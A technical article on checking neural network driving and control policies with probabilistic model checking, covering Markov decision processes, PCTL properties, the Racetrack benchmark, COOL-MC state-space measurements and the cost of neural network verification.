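# Checking neural network policies in large probabilistic models: state space explosion, sampling and measured scaling

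## A trained policy inside a probabilistic model

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system with random behaviour meets a stated requirement. Klauck's doctoral dissertation, *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Saarland University, 2022), gives typical questions, such as how likely a certain failure is in a power plant, or how likely a robot on a production line is to finish its task within a fixed number of steps. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and states the requirement as a formula, and a program called a model checker computes the probability.

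In some of these systems a trained neural network picks the actions, and nobody can tell from its weights how often it will fail. One way to find out is to put the network inside a probabilistic model of its environment, where it makes every decision and a checker works out how often the combined system fails. Klauck and colleagues at Saarland developed one form of this check, deep statistical model checking (DSMC), and measured how much computation it needed on a driving game called Racetrack.

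### States, choices and chance

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a known probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

Klauck gives an example small enough to solve by hand. It has four states: a start s₀, an intermediate state s₁, a goal G and a dead end D. In s₀, action *a* always leads to s₁, while action *c* leads to G with probability 0.6 and to s₁ with probability 0.4. In s₁, action *b* leads to G and action *d* leads to D. A system that reaches G or D stays there.

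The MDP does not specify which action to take, so a policy picks an available action in each state. Policies can in general depend on past states and actions or choose at random, but the ones considered here are memoryless and deterministic, so they always pick the same action in the same state. Fixing every choice this way leaves only the random transitions, which form the induced Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of learned policies for maintaining a network of bridges, notes that this chain fully characterises a policy's observable behaviour, including the probabilities of all outcomes. Checking how a neural network policy behaves in the model therefore means analysing this chain.

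Take the policy that picks *c* in s₀ and *d* in s₁, and write x(s) for the probability of reaching G from state s. Then x(G) = 1 and x(D) = 0. From s₁ the policy goes straight to the dead end, so x(s₁) = 0. From s₀ it gets

x(s₀) = 0.6 · x(G) + 0.4 · x(s₁) = 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6.

To find the best policy, the same calculation takes the maximum over the actions in each state. In s₁ the better action is *b*, which gives x(s₁) = 1. In s₀, action *a* then gives 1 and action *c* gives 0.6 + 0.4 · 1 = 1, so either action attains the best goal probability of 1. A table can list all four policies, with another column for the probability of reaching G without passing through s₁.

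| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Reaches G | Reaches G, never visiting s₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | *d* | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | *b* | 1 | 0.6 |
| *c* | *d* | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Listing every policy is practical only for very small models. A model with 100 states and nine actions per state has 9¹⁰⁰ policies. The state-by-state calculation avoids listing them, but most real models contain loops, so the checker has to solve for all the states together instead of working backwards from the goal.

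### Writing the requirement down

The last two columns of the table correspond to two standard kinds of requirement. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, sets them out in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events along a run. The first is reachability, written ◇G and read "eventually G", which means that the run visits G at some point. The second uses the until operator, U. A run satisfies φ U ψ if it reaches a state where ψ holds and φ holds in every earlier state. The last column gives the probability of ¬s₁ U G, "not s₁ until G".

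A full PCTL property adds a threshold. Gross's example is a robot that has to reach a goal without colliding. P≤0.01(◇ collision) requires the probability of a collision to be at most 0.01, and P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires the probability of reaching the goal without a collision to be at least 0.99. A robot that never moves might satisfy the first property, but it fails the second.

People usually want the probability itself as well as the verdict, and something to compare it with. A model checker can compute the policy's probability from the induced chain, and can use the original MDP to compute P_max and P_min, the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can attain. For eventually and until properties, memoryless deterministic policies can attain these extremes, so P_max is a fair comparison for a network that sees only the current state. This is not generally true for requirements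 with a step limit, such as "reach the goal within 30 steps", because the best action can then depend on how many steps remain.

### One decision or a whole run

Neural network verification is a separate research field that also proves properties of networks, but its proofs concern a single decision. They show whether any input in a given set can make the network produce a bad output, for example, whether a driving network ever accelerates towards a wall one cell away. A successful proof covers every input in the set, however many there are. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) notes that the established verifiers, such as Marabou and α-β-CROWN, check one forward pass through a network (one input, one output), and that a process unfolding over many steps needs a probabilistic formalism.

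The four-state example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose a network wrongly picks *d* in s₁. If it picks *c* in s₀, only 40% of runs reach s₁, and the mistake lowers the goal probability from 1 to 0.6. If it picks *a* in s₀, every run reaches s₁ and the goal probability drops to 0. The same mistake's effect on the goal probability therefore depends on what the network picks in s₀.

Gross had large language models write the weights of small policy networks, then checked the resulting policies exactly. One task required the policy to keep a fuel reserve. In one run, an edit aimed at individual decisions raised the network's agreement with a dataset of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the edited network violated the fuel requirement. A network can therefore choose the optimal action more often and still do worse at its task. A round of feedback from the model checker repaired the network.

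*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined a neural network without using a probabilistic model. The network compresses an early prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The paper used closed-loop verification, which treats the network and the aircraft as one system evolving over time, and found the compression unsafe.

A yes-or-no verdict of that kind is less useful when the environment is random enough that even a perfect policy sometimes fails. It then makes more sense to ask how often the policy fails and how much of that failure the network could have avoided. But the answer depends on the model. If the real road is more slippery than the modelled one, the computed probability is wrong, whereas a proof about the network's outputs still holds.

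### Racetrack

Racetrack started as a pen-and-paper game in which a vehicle has to get from the start line to the goal without crashing. The map is a grid whose cells are start, goal, free road or wall. AI researchers later adopted the game as a benchmark for MDP algorithms. Klauck uses three maps from that literature, including Barto-big, which measures 30 × 33 cells.

The vehicle's state consists of its position (x, y) and velocity (d_x, d_y), all integers, plus two flags that record whether it has crashed or reached the goal. In each step the driver picks one of nine accelerations: −1, 0 or +1 along each axis. The model adds the acceleration to the velocity and then the new velocity to the position. The ground is slippery, so with a set probability the acceleration fails and the vehicle keeps its old velocity. Klauck sets this probability to 20% in the experiments on driving quality and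 to 10% in those on scaling, where the very large maps would otherwise be too hard.

Suppose the vehicle is at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0), and the driver chooses (+1, +1). With probability 0.8 the velocity becomes (3, 1) and the vehicle lands on (8, 6). With probability 0.2 the velocity stays (2, 0) and the vehicle lands on (7, 5). The model also checks the cells in between, by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and rounding each to the nearest cell. The move to (8, 6) passes through (6, 5) and (7, 6), so a wall at (7, 6) causes a crash even if (8, 6) is free. The vehicle also crashes if it leaves the grid.

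Because velocity changes by at most one unit per step in each direction, mistakes can take several steps to show. A vehicle moving straight ahead at speed 4 that brakes fully covers 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 more cells before it stops. If there is a wall right behind those six cells and no room to steer, all four braking actions have to work at the first attempt. At a 20% failure rate, the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The other 59% of runs hit the wall even though the driver braked correctly at every step. The mistake was arriving there at speed 4, and a check of the braking decisions alone would not find it.

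Klauck evaluates the crash probability, ◇crashed, and the goal probability, ¬crashed U goal. The goal property is more demanding because, as with the motionless robot, a car can avoid crashing without ever reaching the goal. This happens on Barto-big, where the two probabilities do not add up to 1 for many starting cells in the first half of the map. Klauck finds an area near the start line where the network had learned to drive in circles or stop.

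One can compute either property from any starting cell, with the vehicle at rest. The project's web page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, shows the results as a heat map, where each cell's colour gives the chance of safely reaching the goal from there. Such maps are more informative when compared with the best attainable probabilities. In one stress test, Klauck raised the failure probability from the 20% used in training to 50% and computed those optimal values for the same road with an exact model checker. Even the optimal policy could not reach the goal with certainty. The network matched it only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere, a gap that the slippery road alone cannot explain.

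### The network that drives

The network is a feed-forward one, meaning that numbers pass through its layers in one direction only. Each hidden layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b and applies the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), to each entry:

h′ = max(0, W h + b).

The output layer does the same without the ReLU. Since max(0, z) is either zero or z itself, the whole network is piecewise linear.

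In the Racetrack experiments the network takes 15 whole numbers as input:

- position (2) and velocity (2)
- distance to the nearest wall in eight directions (8)
- horizontal and vertical difference to the goal (2), and the sum of their absolute values (1)

The 15 inputs feed into two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, followed by nine outputs, one per acceleration. The policy chooses the acceleration with the largest output. The network has 5,769 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards. On a fixed map, the vehicle's position and velocity determine all 15 inputs, so the policy is memoryless and the induced Markov chain needs no states beyond those of the model.

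Klauck's group trained the network by deep Q-learning. The network learns to estimate, for each action in a given state, the total reward the agent will receive if it takes that action and then always chooses the action with the highest estimate. The agent plays many episodes by trial and error, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights based on the rewards the agent collects.

The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and between −50 and −20 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step to encourage short routes. Klauck acknowledges that these values were used because training works with them. The vehicle learned to stand still or circle when the penalty was harsher, and to crash quickly when it was milder.

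The training objective therefore differs from the property to be verified, and the two can favour different policies. For example, a fast route might reach the goal at step 20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise crash at that step, while a slow route always reaches the goal at step 60. Even with the harshest penalty, the fast route has an expected discounted reward of about 70, against about 55 for the slow one. Training would favour the fast route even though it is less likely to reach the goal. A high training score is some evidence that a policy drives well, but the policy still needs to be checked.

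That check faces two difficulties. The number of states grows exponentially as a model gains variables or components (the state space explosion), until an exact computation runs out of memory or time. The network is also hard to analyse, and proving something about even a single decision can take a lot of computation. Klauck stresses that verifying the behaviour of the whole system combines the two difficulties, because it must cover every situation that a sequence of network decisions may lead to. DSMC avoids both by simulating runs and calling the network only in the states they visit, but it gives an estimate with a statistical error bound instead of an exact probability.

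## Deciding whether the whole state space can be enumerated

An exact check needs a list of every state the system can reach. If the list fits in memory, routine numerical methods give the probability with no sampling error. Otherwise, the check usually fails outright, sometimes after hours of work, so it is useful to estimate the number of reachable states first.

### How the exact computation works

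The model checker begins with the start state. For each available action, it looks up the possible next states and their probabilities, gives every new state a number and stores the transitions. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Most pairs of states have no transition between them, so the checker stores only the transitions that exist.

For a Markov chain this yields one equation per state, as in the four-state example. Apart from goal states (value 1) and states that cannot reach the goal (value 0), every state gets

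x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A real model may have millions of these equations, and most tools solve them by repetition. Value iteration first sets x to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then keeps recomputing every state's value from the current values of its successors. After k rounds, x(s) is the probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so the values climb towards the true answer. For an MDP, each round also takes the maximum over the actions.

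*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* compares value iteration with the main alternatives. Linear programming can solve the same problem in polynomial time, while value iteration may need exponential time in the worst case. The guide's experiments still support value iteration, or a variant called optimistic value iteration, as a sensible default.

Value iteration is not fully exact, because it has to stop after a finite number of rounds. Suppose a car is stuck and each attempt to free it works with probability 0.1. The true probability that it eventually gets free is 1, but after k rounds value iteration gives 1 − 0.9ᵏ. A tool that stops once a round changes the value by less than 0.001 will stop at round 45 with 0.991, an error almost nine times the tolerance. Klauck describes a track of the tool competition QComp for methods like this, which often come within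 0.001 of the right answer but do not guarantee it. Safer variants also compute an upper bound and stop when the upper and lower bounds are close enough. All of these methods cover every reachable state, which simulation does not.

Memory usually runs out before time does. Each round of the computation reads every transition once, which is quick, but the transitions all have to stay in memory for the next round. In one experiment, a laptop checked a chain with 52 million transitions in about five minutes but could not check one with 89 million.

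### Three objects on a grid

That experiment comes from *COOL-MC*, a 2022 paper by Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez that introduced a tool of the same name. The tool connects trained policies to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker. In one of its test models, collision avoidance, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on an n × n grid. The ground is slick, so the agent sometimes stays where it is.

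Each object can be on any of n² cells, and every combination of positions is a separate state. That gives n² · n² · n² = n⁶ states:

- n = 10: 1,000,000
- n = 11: 1,771,561
- n = 12: 2,985,984

Lengthening each side of the grid by two cells triples the number of states. A fourth object would multiply the count by another n², giving 10⁸ states at n = 10. For a fixed number of objects, the count grows only as a power of n, so the state space explosion comes from adding objects.

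Adding memory raises the largest feasible n only slowly. The laptop had 8 GB of memory and could handle n = 11. If memory use grows in proportion to n⁶, a server with 1 TB, 128 times as much, would only reach about n = 24.

The length of a model's source code is a poor guide to the size of its state space. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the huge models in standard benchmark sets rarely come from large amounts of hand-written code. They come from parameters, such as the number of participants in a protocol, set to large values. Changing one constant can be enough to make a model too large to enumerate.

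Multiplying the ranges of all the variables gives an upper limit on the number of states, but the true number can be far lower. A 2026 study with the tool *COOL-MC* models a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire within days. The state records the weekday, the stock in each of five age classes, the pending order and a two-valued phase marker. The five stock levels and the pending order each range from 0 to 30, so the product is 7 · 31⁶ · 2, or about 12.4 billion. Storm found only 1,684,220 reachable states, partly because the model forbids orders that would overfill the store. Even when the product is very large, it is therefore worth running the exploration to count the reachable states, because an exact check may still be possible.

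### Building only what the network reaches

To find out how often one particular network fails, the checker needs only the induced Markov chain. COOL-MC builds it directly, without first constructing the full MDP:

1. It takes a state, beginning with the start state, and checks whether the property is already decided there. If so, it goes no further from that state.
2. Otherwise it feeds the state's variables into the network and reads off the chosen action.
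3. It looks up that action's possible next states and their probabilities in the model, and adds them to the chain.
4. It repeats this for every state it has not seen before. When none remain, it passes the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

The tool queries the network once per state and doesn't need to analyze its weights. A larger network makes each query slower but adds no states, so the remaining difficulty is the number of states.

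The 2022 results show how much the method saved on different models. In Taxi, a cab carries passengers on a small grid without running out of fuel. Crazy Climber and James Bond are simplified Atari games. Times are in seconds.

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 | 0 |
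| Stock Market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

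On a 2022 laptop, Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 collision model. With the policy fixed, the same laptop could check grids up to 11 × 11. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC spent almost two hours building the chain, and then the check failed. These sizes are a poor guide to the largest model a current server could handle, but on any machine, fixing the policy raises the size limit without removing it.

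In the collision model, fixing the policy cut the number of transitions about fourfold but the number of states by only about 5 to 7%. The transitions fell by that factor because the agent has four actions and the policy keeps only one in each state. The number of states hardly changed because the obstacles move regardless of what the agent does. Every combination of positions eventually occurs, so the resulting chain has exactly n⁶ states.

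In Taxi, each new passenger appears at random at one of a few fixed places, but the policy otherwise determines where the cab goes, and a sensible policy uses only a few routes. States in which the cab is elsewhere or has a different amount of fuel left never occur, which reduces the number of states from 8,576 to 252.

So fixing the policy always saves transitions, but it saves many states only where the agent's decisions determine what happens next. Racetrack looks closer to Taxi in this respect, since only the car moves. However, computing the goal probability from every cell of the map requires exploring from every cell, which brings many of the states back.

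Building the model took far longer than checking it, and the paper calls building the tool's bottleneck. On the larger collision grids, building averaged about 2 milliseconds per state. The later bridge-maintenance study, *COOL-MC*, suggests that most of this time is spent querying the policy. Building and checking a chain of 27,033 states took under a minute, but a smaller chain of 18,218 states took half an hour when the study altered one of the network's inputs before every query.

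### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to each action and then draws one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends COOL-MC to these policies. The method follows every action that has a probability above zero and multiplies the probability of each outcome by the probability of the action. If the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to state B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

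The chain loses most of its size advantage over the full MDP when the policy gives every action some chance. In a 5 × 5 version of the collision model, following only the most likely action in each state gave 625 states, while following all actions gave 15,625, the same as the full MDP. The smaller count is 5⁴, which would result if the agent never left its cell and only the two obstacles moved. Following all actions lets the agent reach all 25 cells, which raises the count to 5⁶.

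Checking only the small chain, built by taking the most likely action in every state, can give a very poor approximation of the policy as trained. For Gross and Spieker's Crazy Climber policy, the probability of a collision was 0 in the small chain but 1 for the policy as trained.

The timings also confirm that including the policy network accounts for most of the running time. Storm built and checked the full 5 × 5 model in 2 seconds without a network, but took 1,325 seconds for the same number of states when the stochastic policy was included.

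### What the tool handled in 2026

Three applications of COOL-MC from early 2026 ran on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Two are the blood bank and the network of three bridges. The third, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), uses a model of intensive-care treatment that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records.

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions |
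| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 |

The platelet policy cut the states by more than 99%, while the sepsis policy did not remove any. Estimating the remaining transitions by dividing by the number of actions can also be too optimistic. The sepsis model has 25 treatments, but its transitions fell only by a factor of 3.2, because the actions the policy picks have about 49 possible next states on average, compared with about 6 for all actions in the model.

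The size of the chain also depends on the property being checked. In the bridge model, computing the probability that any bridge ever fails required 27,856 states. Computing the probability that any bridge ever falls into poor condition required 5,174, because COOL-MC stops exploring a run as soon as a bridge reaches that condition.

All three full models also fitted into memory, so the studies could compare each policy with the best possible one. The sepsis policy reached a survival probability of 0.8751, the maximum possible in this model. The platelet policy ran out of stock within 200 steps with probability 2.9%, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the optimal policy, so nearly all of that risk was avoidable. With only the induced chain, one can compute how often the network fails but not how much of that risk is avoidable.

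None of these models is larger than the biggest one COOL-MC checked in 2022, but they are demonstrations for particular applications, so they do not show where the limit now lies. Still, Gross, whose November 2026 experiments used at most 16,496 states, names the number of states and transitions as the method's limit. The difficulty extends beyond one tool, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) concludes that reasoning over many steps still takes enough computation to limit scalability significantly. It also finds that methods for single decisions are more mature.

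### A memory estimate for Racetrack

A Racetrack map refined until the model has 150 million states would need about 32 GB to store every outcome. Each state has nine accelerations with two outcomes each, and each outcome takes about 12 bytes: 8 for the probability and 4 for the number of the next state.

- Full MDP: 150 million × 9 × 2 × 12 bytes ≈ 32 GB
- Chain with the policy fixed: 150 million × 2 × 12 bytes = 3.6 GB

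The first figure is slightly too high, because choosing not to accelerate has the same outcome whether or not the action works. Both figures underestimate total memory because they leave out the states themselves, the index the checker uses to detect repeated states, and the values it is computing. At 8 bytes each, one set of values for 150 million states adds 1.2 GB.

The 2022 collision results suggest how far actual memory use can exceed the simple estimate. At 12 bytes per transition, the 11 × 11 chain needs 0.63 GB and the 12 × 12 chain 1.07 GB, but only the first fitted on the 8 GB laptop. Actual use was therefore roughly 7 to 13 times the estimate. At that ratio, Racetrack would need 27 to 46 GB instead of 3.6 GB for the chain, and several hundred GB instead of 32 GB for the full MDP. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because another tool could use much less memory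 and Racetrack has far fewer transitions per state than the collision model.

Querying the network also takes time. At 2.2 milliseconds per state, 150 million states would take nearly four days. Most of that would probably be overhead that a better implementation could avoid, because the Racetrack network is so small that evaluating it should take microseconds.

### Ways to store or visit fewer states

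Abstraction, symmetry reduction and symbolic storage make it possible to handle larger state spaces. Azeem and colleagues judge that these techniques work well for systems without probabilities but are harder to apply efficiently to probabilistic ones.

Decision diagrams are the main form of symbolic storage. A decision diagram represents a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables, and stores identical parts of the graph only once. The set of all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of a hundred switches needs a single node, because every setting is in the set. This works as long as the model is regular, but the probabilities that value iteration computes often are not. If a million states have a million different values, the diagram needs at least a million end nodes and takes more space than a plain list. Some tools therefore use diagrams for the set of states and ordinary arrays for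 the numbers. A neural network may add more irregularity, since it can choose different actions in similar states.

Bisimulation merges states that behave identically with respect to the property. If the two obstacles in the collision model follow the same rules, merging states that differ only by swapping them roughly halves the number of states. The reduction is much larger with many identical components. But the network receives the obstacles' coordinates in a fixed order, so it may brake for an obstacle in the first slot and not for the same obstacle in the second. The two states then behave differently, and merging them would give a wrong answer. The usual procedure also builds the full model before shrinking it, so it doesn't help when the full model is too large to fit in memory. Reductions that work on the model's description avoid this problem, but they can only use structure that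 is visible in the description.

Disk-based checking keeps the states and transitions on a hard drive and reads them in sequence. The checker mcsta, part of the Modest Toolset, works this way, and the technique has handled benchmark models of up to 3.5 billion states. In the collision model, that would correspond to n = 38 with three objects, or n = 15 with four. The gain is large but fixed, so the state space soon outgrows it as n or the number of objects increases. Using a disk also doesn't reduce the number of network queries. At 2.2 milliseconds each, 3.5 billion queries would take about three months.

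Heuristic search never visits most of the states. Klauck's tool Modysh adapts it from automated planning. To find the highest probability of reaching a goal, Modysh first assumes that every state has the best possible value, 1. It then follows the best-looking actions from the start state, correcting the values of the states it visits. If an action looks worse than another even under the optimistic assumption, Modysh doesn't need to explore the states it leads to.

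Loops can cause such a search to return a wrong value. In one of Klauck's examples, state s₀ leads to s₁. From s₁, one action returns to s₀ and another leads to s₂, which reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and a dead end otherwise. Every state starts with the value 1, so both actions initially have the same value. The search may cycle between s₀ and s₁ without changing any value and stop with the wrong answer of 1. After each search, Modysh checks for such traps and merges the states in each trap into one. The next search then has to continue to s₂, and it finds the correct value of 0.6.

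Modysh can solve some very large models after visiting a small fraction of their states. Klauck scaled up several benchmarks by running up to 100 identical processes in parallel. One had 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, and Modysh solved it after visiting about 1,700. Of the 58 benchmark instances that Klauck added to the study, Modysh solved 53, Storm 40 and mcsta 38. Of the 36 instances from QComp, Modysh solved 12, Storm 30 and mcsta 29. Klauck chose some of the added instances to show the benefit of a partial search, and the very large ones all consist of parallel processes with a symmetric structure. Requirements with a step limit are also harder for Modysh because it must store a step counter in each state, which multiplies the number of different states.

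Modysh has a more basic limitation for checking a trained network. It saves work by ignoring inferior actions, but a fixed policy has only one action per state, so there are none to ignore, and every state that action can lead to matters. Modysh can still compute the best attainable probability for comparison, but it offers little help in computing the probability the network achieves.

Skipping unlikely states works for a fixed policy if an approximate answer is enough. PRISM-TUMheuristics, a model checker from the Technical University of Munich, can leave out states that a run hardly ever reaches. If the probability of reaching any omitted state is 0.001, leaving them all out changes the result by at most 0.001. This helps when most runs stay within a small core of states. In the collision model, the obstacles spread over the whole grid, so there is no such core.

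A last resort is to check a smaller version of the model and hope that the result also holds for the full model. Azeem and colleagues find good policies in a similar way, by solving small instances exactly and learning a decision tree from the optimal choices. The tree can then be applied to instances of any size. They report that the resulting policies are mostly close to optimal where they could make the comparison, but they cannot guarantee this for models that are too large to check. Gross's experiments with a taxi model show the risk for neural networks. Six networks completed two jobs with probability 1, but when Gross checked them on three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Those two failed in states that occur only after the second job, so the two-job check could not detect the fault.

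### When to choose the exact check

Exact checking is the better choice when the induced chain fits comfortably into memory and there is time to query the network once per state. The simplest way to find out is to start building the chain from the states of interest and watch the number of states. If new states become rare after some tens of thousands, as they would have in the platelet and bridge models, exact checking takes only minutes. If the number keeps growing, the number of transitions per state gives a memory estimate, which should be multiplied by about ten unless the tool's actual memory use is known. Judging by the published results, a laptop with 8 GB of memory can handle a chain of 50 million transitions.

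When failures are rare, it is worth the effort to make the chain small enough to enumerate. The bridge policy exhausts its maintenance budget with a probability of 1.17 in a million. Storm computed this from 27,033 states in under a minute, whereas simulation would encounter the event on average about once in 850,000 runs. The effort is also worthwhile for finding out how much of the failure another policy could have avoided, although this needs the full MDP or a model that suits Modysh. If the chain is still too large after these reductions, or if there is only a simulator and the transition probabilities are unknown, the state space cannot be enumerated.

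## The cost of proving properties of the network itself

COOL-MC queries the network once for every state. This is too slow for billions of states and impossible for a continuous state, such as an aircraft's altitude, which can take infinitely many values. A proof about the network covers a whole region of states without querying each one. But each proof takes a lot of computation, and a probabilistic check may need millions of them.

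### Active and inactive neurons

A ReLU neuron is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, so checking whether it can produce a bad output is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. The Racetrack network has 128 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Most may never occur. If all 128 neurons were in one layer and the network had only two inputs, each neuron would switch along a straight line in the plane, and 128 lines cut a plane into at most 8,257 pieces. But with 15 inputs, the limit is above 10¹⁹.

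Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, showed that the decision problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because one linear program can check an activation pattern that permits a bad output. It is NP-hard because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses this encoding to test verifiers for bugs. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" can become the neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which outputs 1 if the values break the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. Two more neurons per variable can rule out fractions, since max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The benchmark's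 networks have exactly one neuron per clause and two per variable, so at most 700 for 100 variables and 500 clauses. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

Finding the probability of a bad output requires more than a yes-or-no answer. Marzari and colleagues note that computing exactly how much of an input region leads to bad outputs is #P-hard. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves the same for recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next.

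### Bounding a network with two neurons

Verifiers avoid going through the patterns one by one by computing bounds that hold for many patterns together. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let x be the distance to a wall, between 0 and 4 cells, and let

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 2), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

Here y is the score for braking minus the score for accelerating, so the network brakes whenever y is positive. It always brakes, because y is 0.5 for x up to 1, rises to 1.5 at x = 2 and stays at 1.5 after that.

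The way to prove this that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons that feed into it. If x lies between 0 and 4, then h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2. This gives y a lower bound of 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires x ≤ 1, with h₂ = 2, which requires x = 4.

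Splitting the input range into smaller pieces reduces the error:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Interval bound on y | True range of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 |

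The proof takes five bound computations and ends with three pieces, 0 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. One input requires little computation, but halving each input's range once in a 15-input network produces 32,768 pieces.

The leading verifiers use tighter bounds that keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then for any α between 0 and 1,

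α · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

For x between 0 and 4, the left side gives h₁ ≥ α(x − 1) and the right side gives h₂ ≤ x/2. Together they give

y ≥ α(x − 1) − x/2 + 0.5.

Setting α = ½ cancels the terms in x and gives the bound y ≥ 0, the best for any α. This is much better than −1.5, but it does not quite prove that y is positive.

One split, on whether the second neuron is active, finishes the proof. If it is inactive, then h₂ = 0 and y is at least 0.5. If it is active, then x is above 2, so the first neuron is also active and y = (x − 1) − (x − 2) + 0.5 = 1.5. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits into cases where the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats. In the worst case it still visits exponentially many cases.

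A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice as a set of constraints. It gives each undecided neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the values of a. A neuron that is always active or always inactive in the input region needs no such variable and no split.

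How hard a property is to prove therefore depends heavily on how many neurons switch within the region, and the number of weights alone is a poor guide. For example, the competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more neurons switch, without changing the function it computes, and the same property becomes harder to prove.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition gives each verifier a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The verifier has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 such problems, and most of the 13 tools ran on a machine with one 24 GB graphics card.

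| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, used linear bounds and branch and bound to solve 94% of the problems. It had also won the year before, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

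SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. More elaborate methods therefore mainly add proofs, which are what a safety argument needs.

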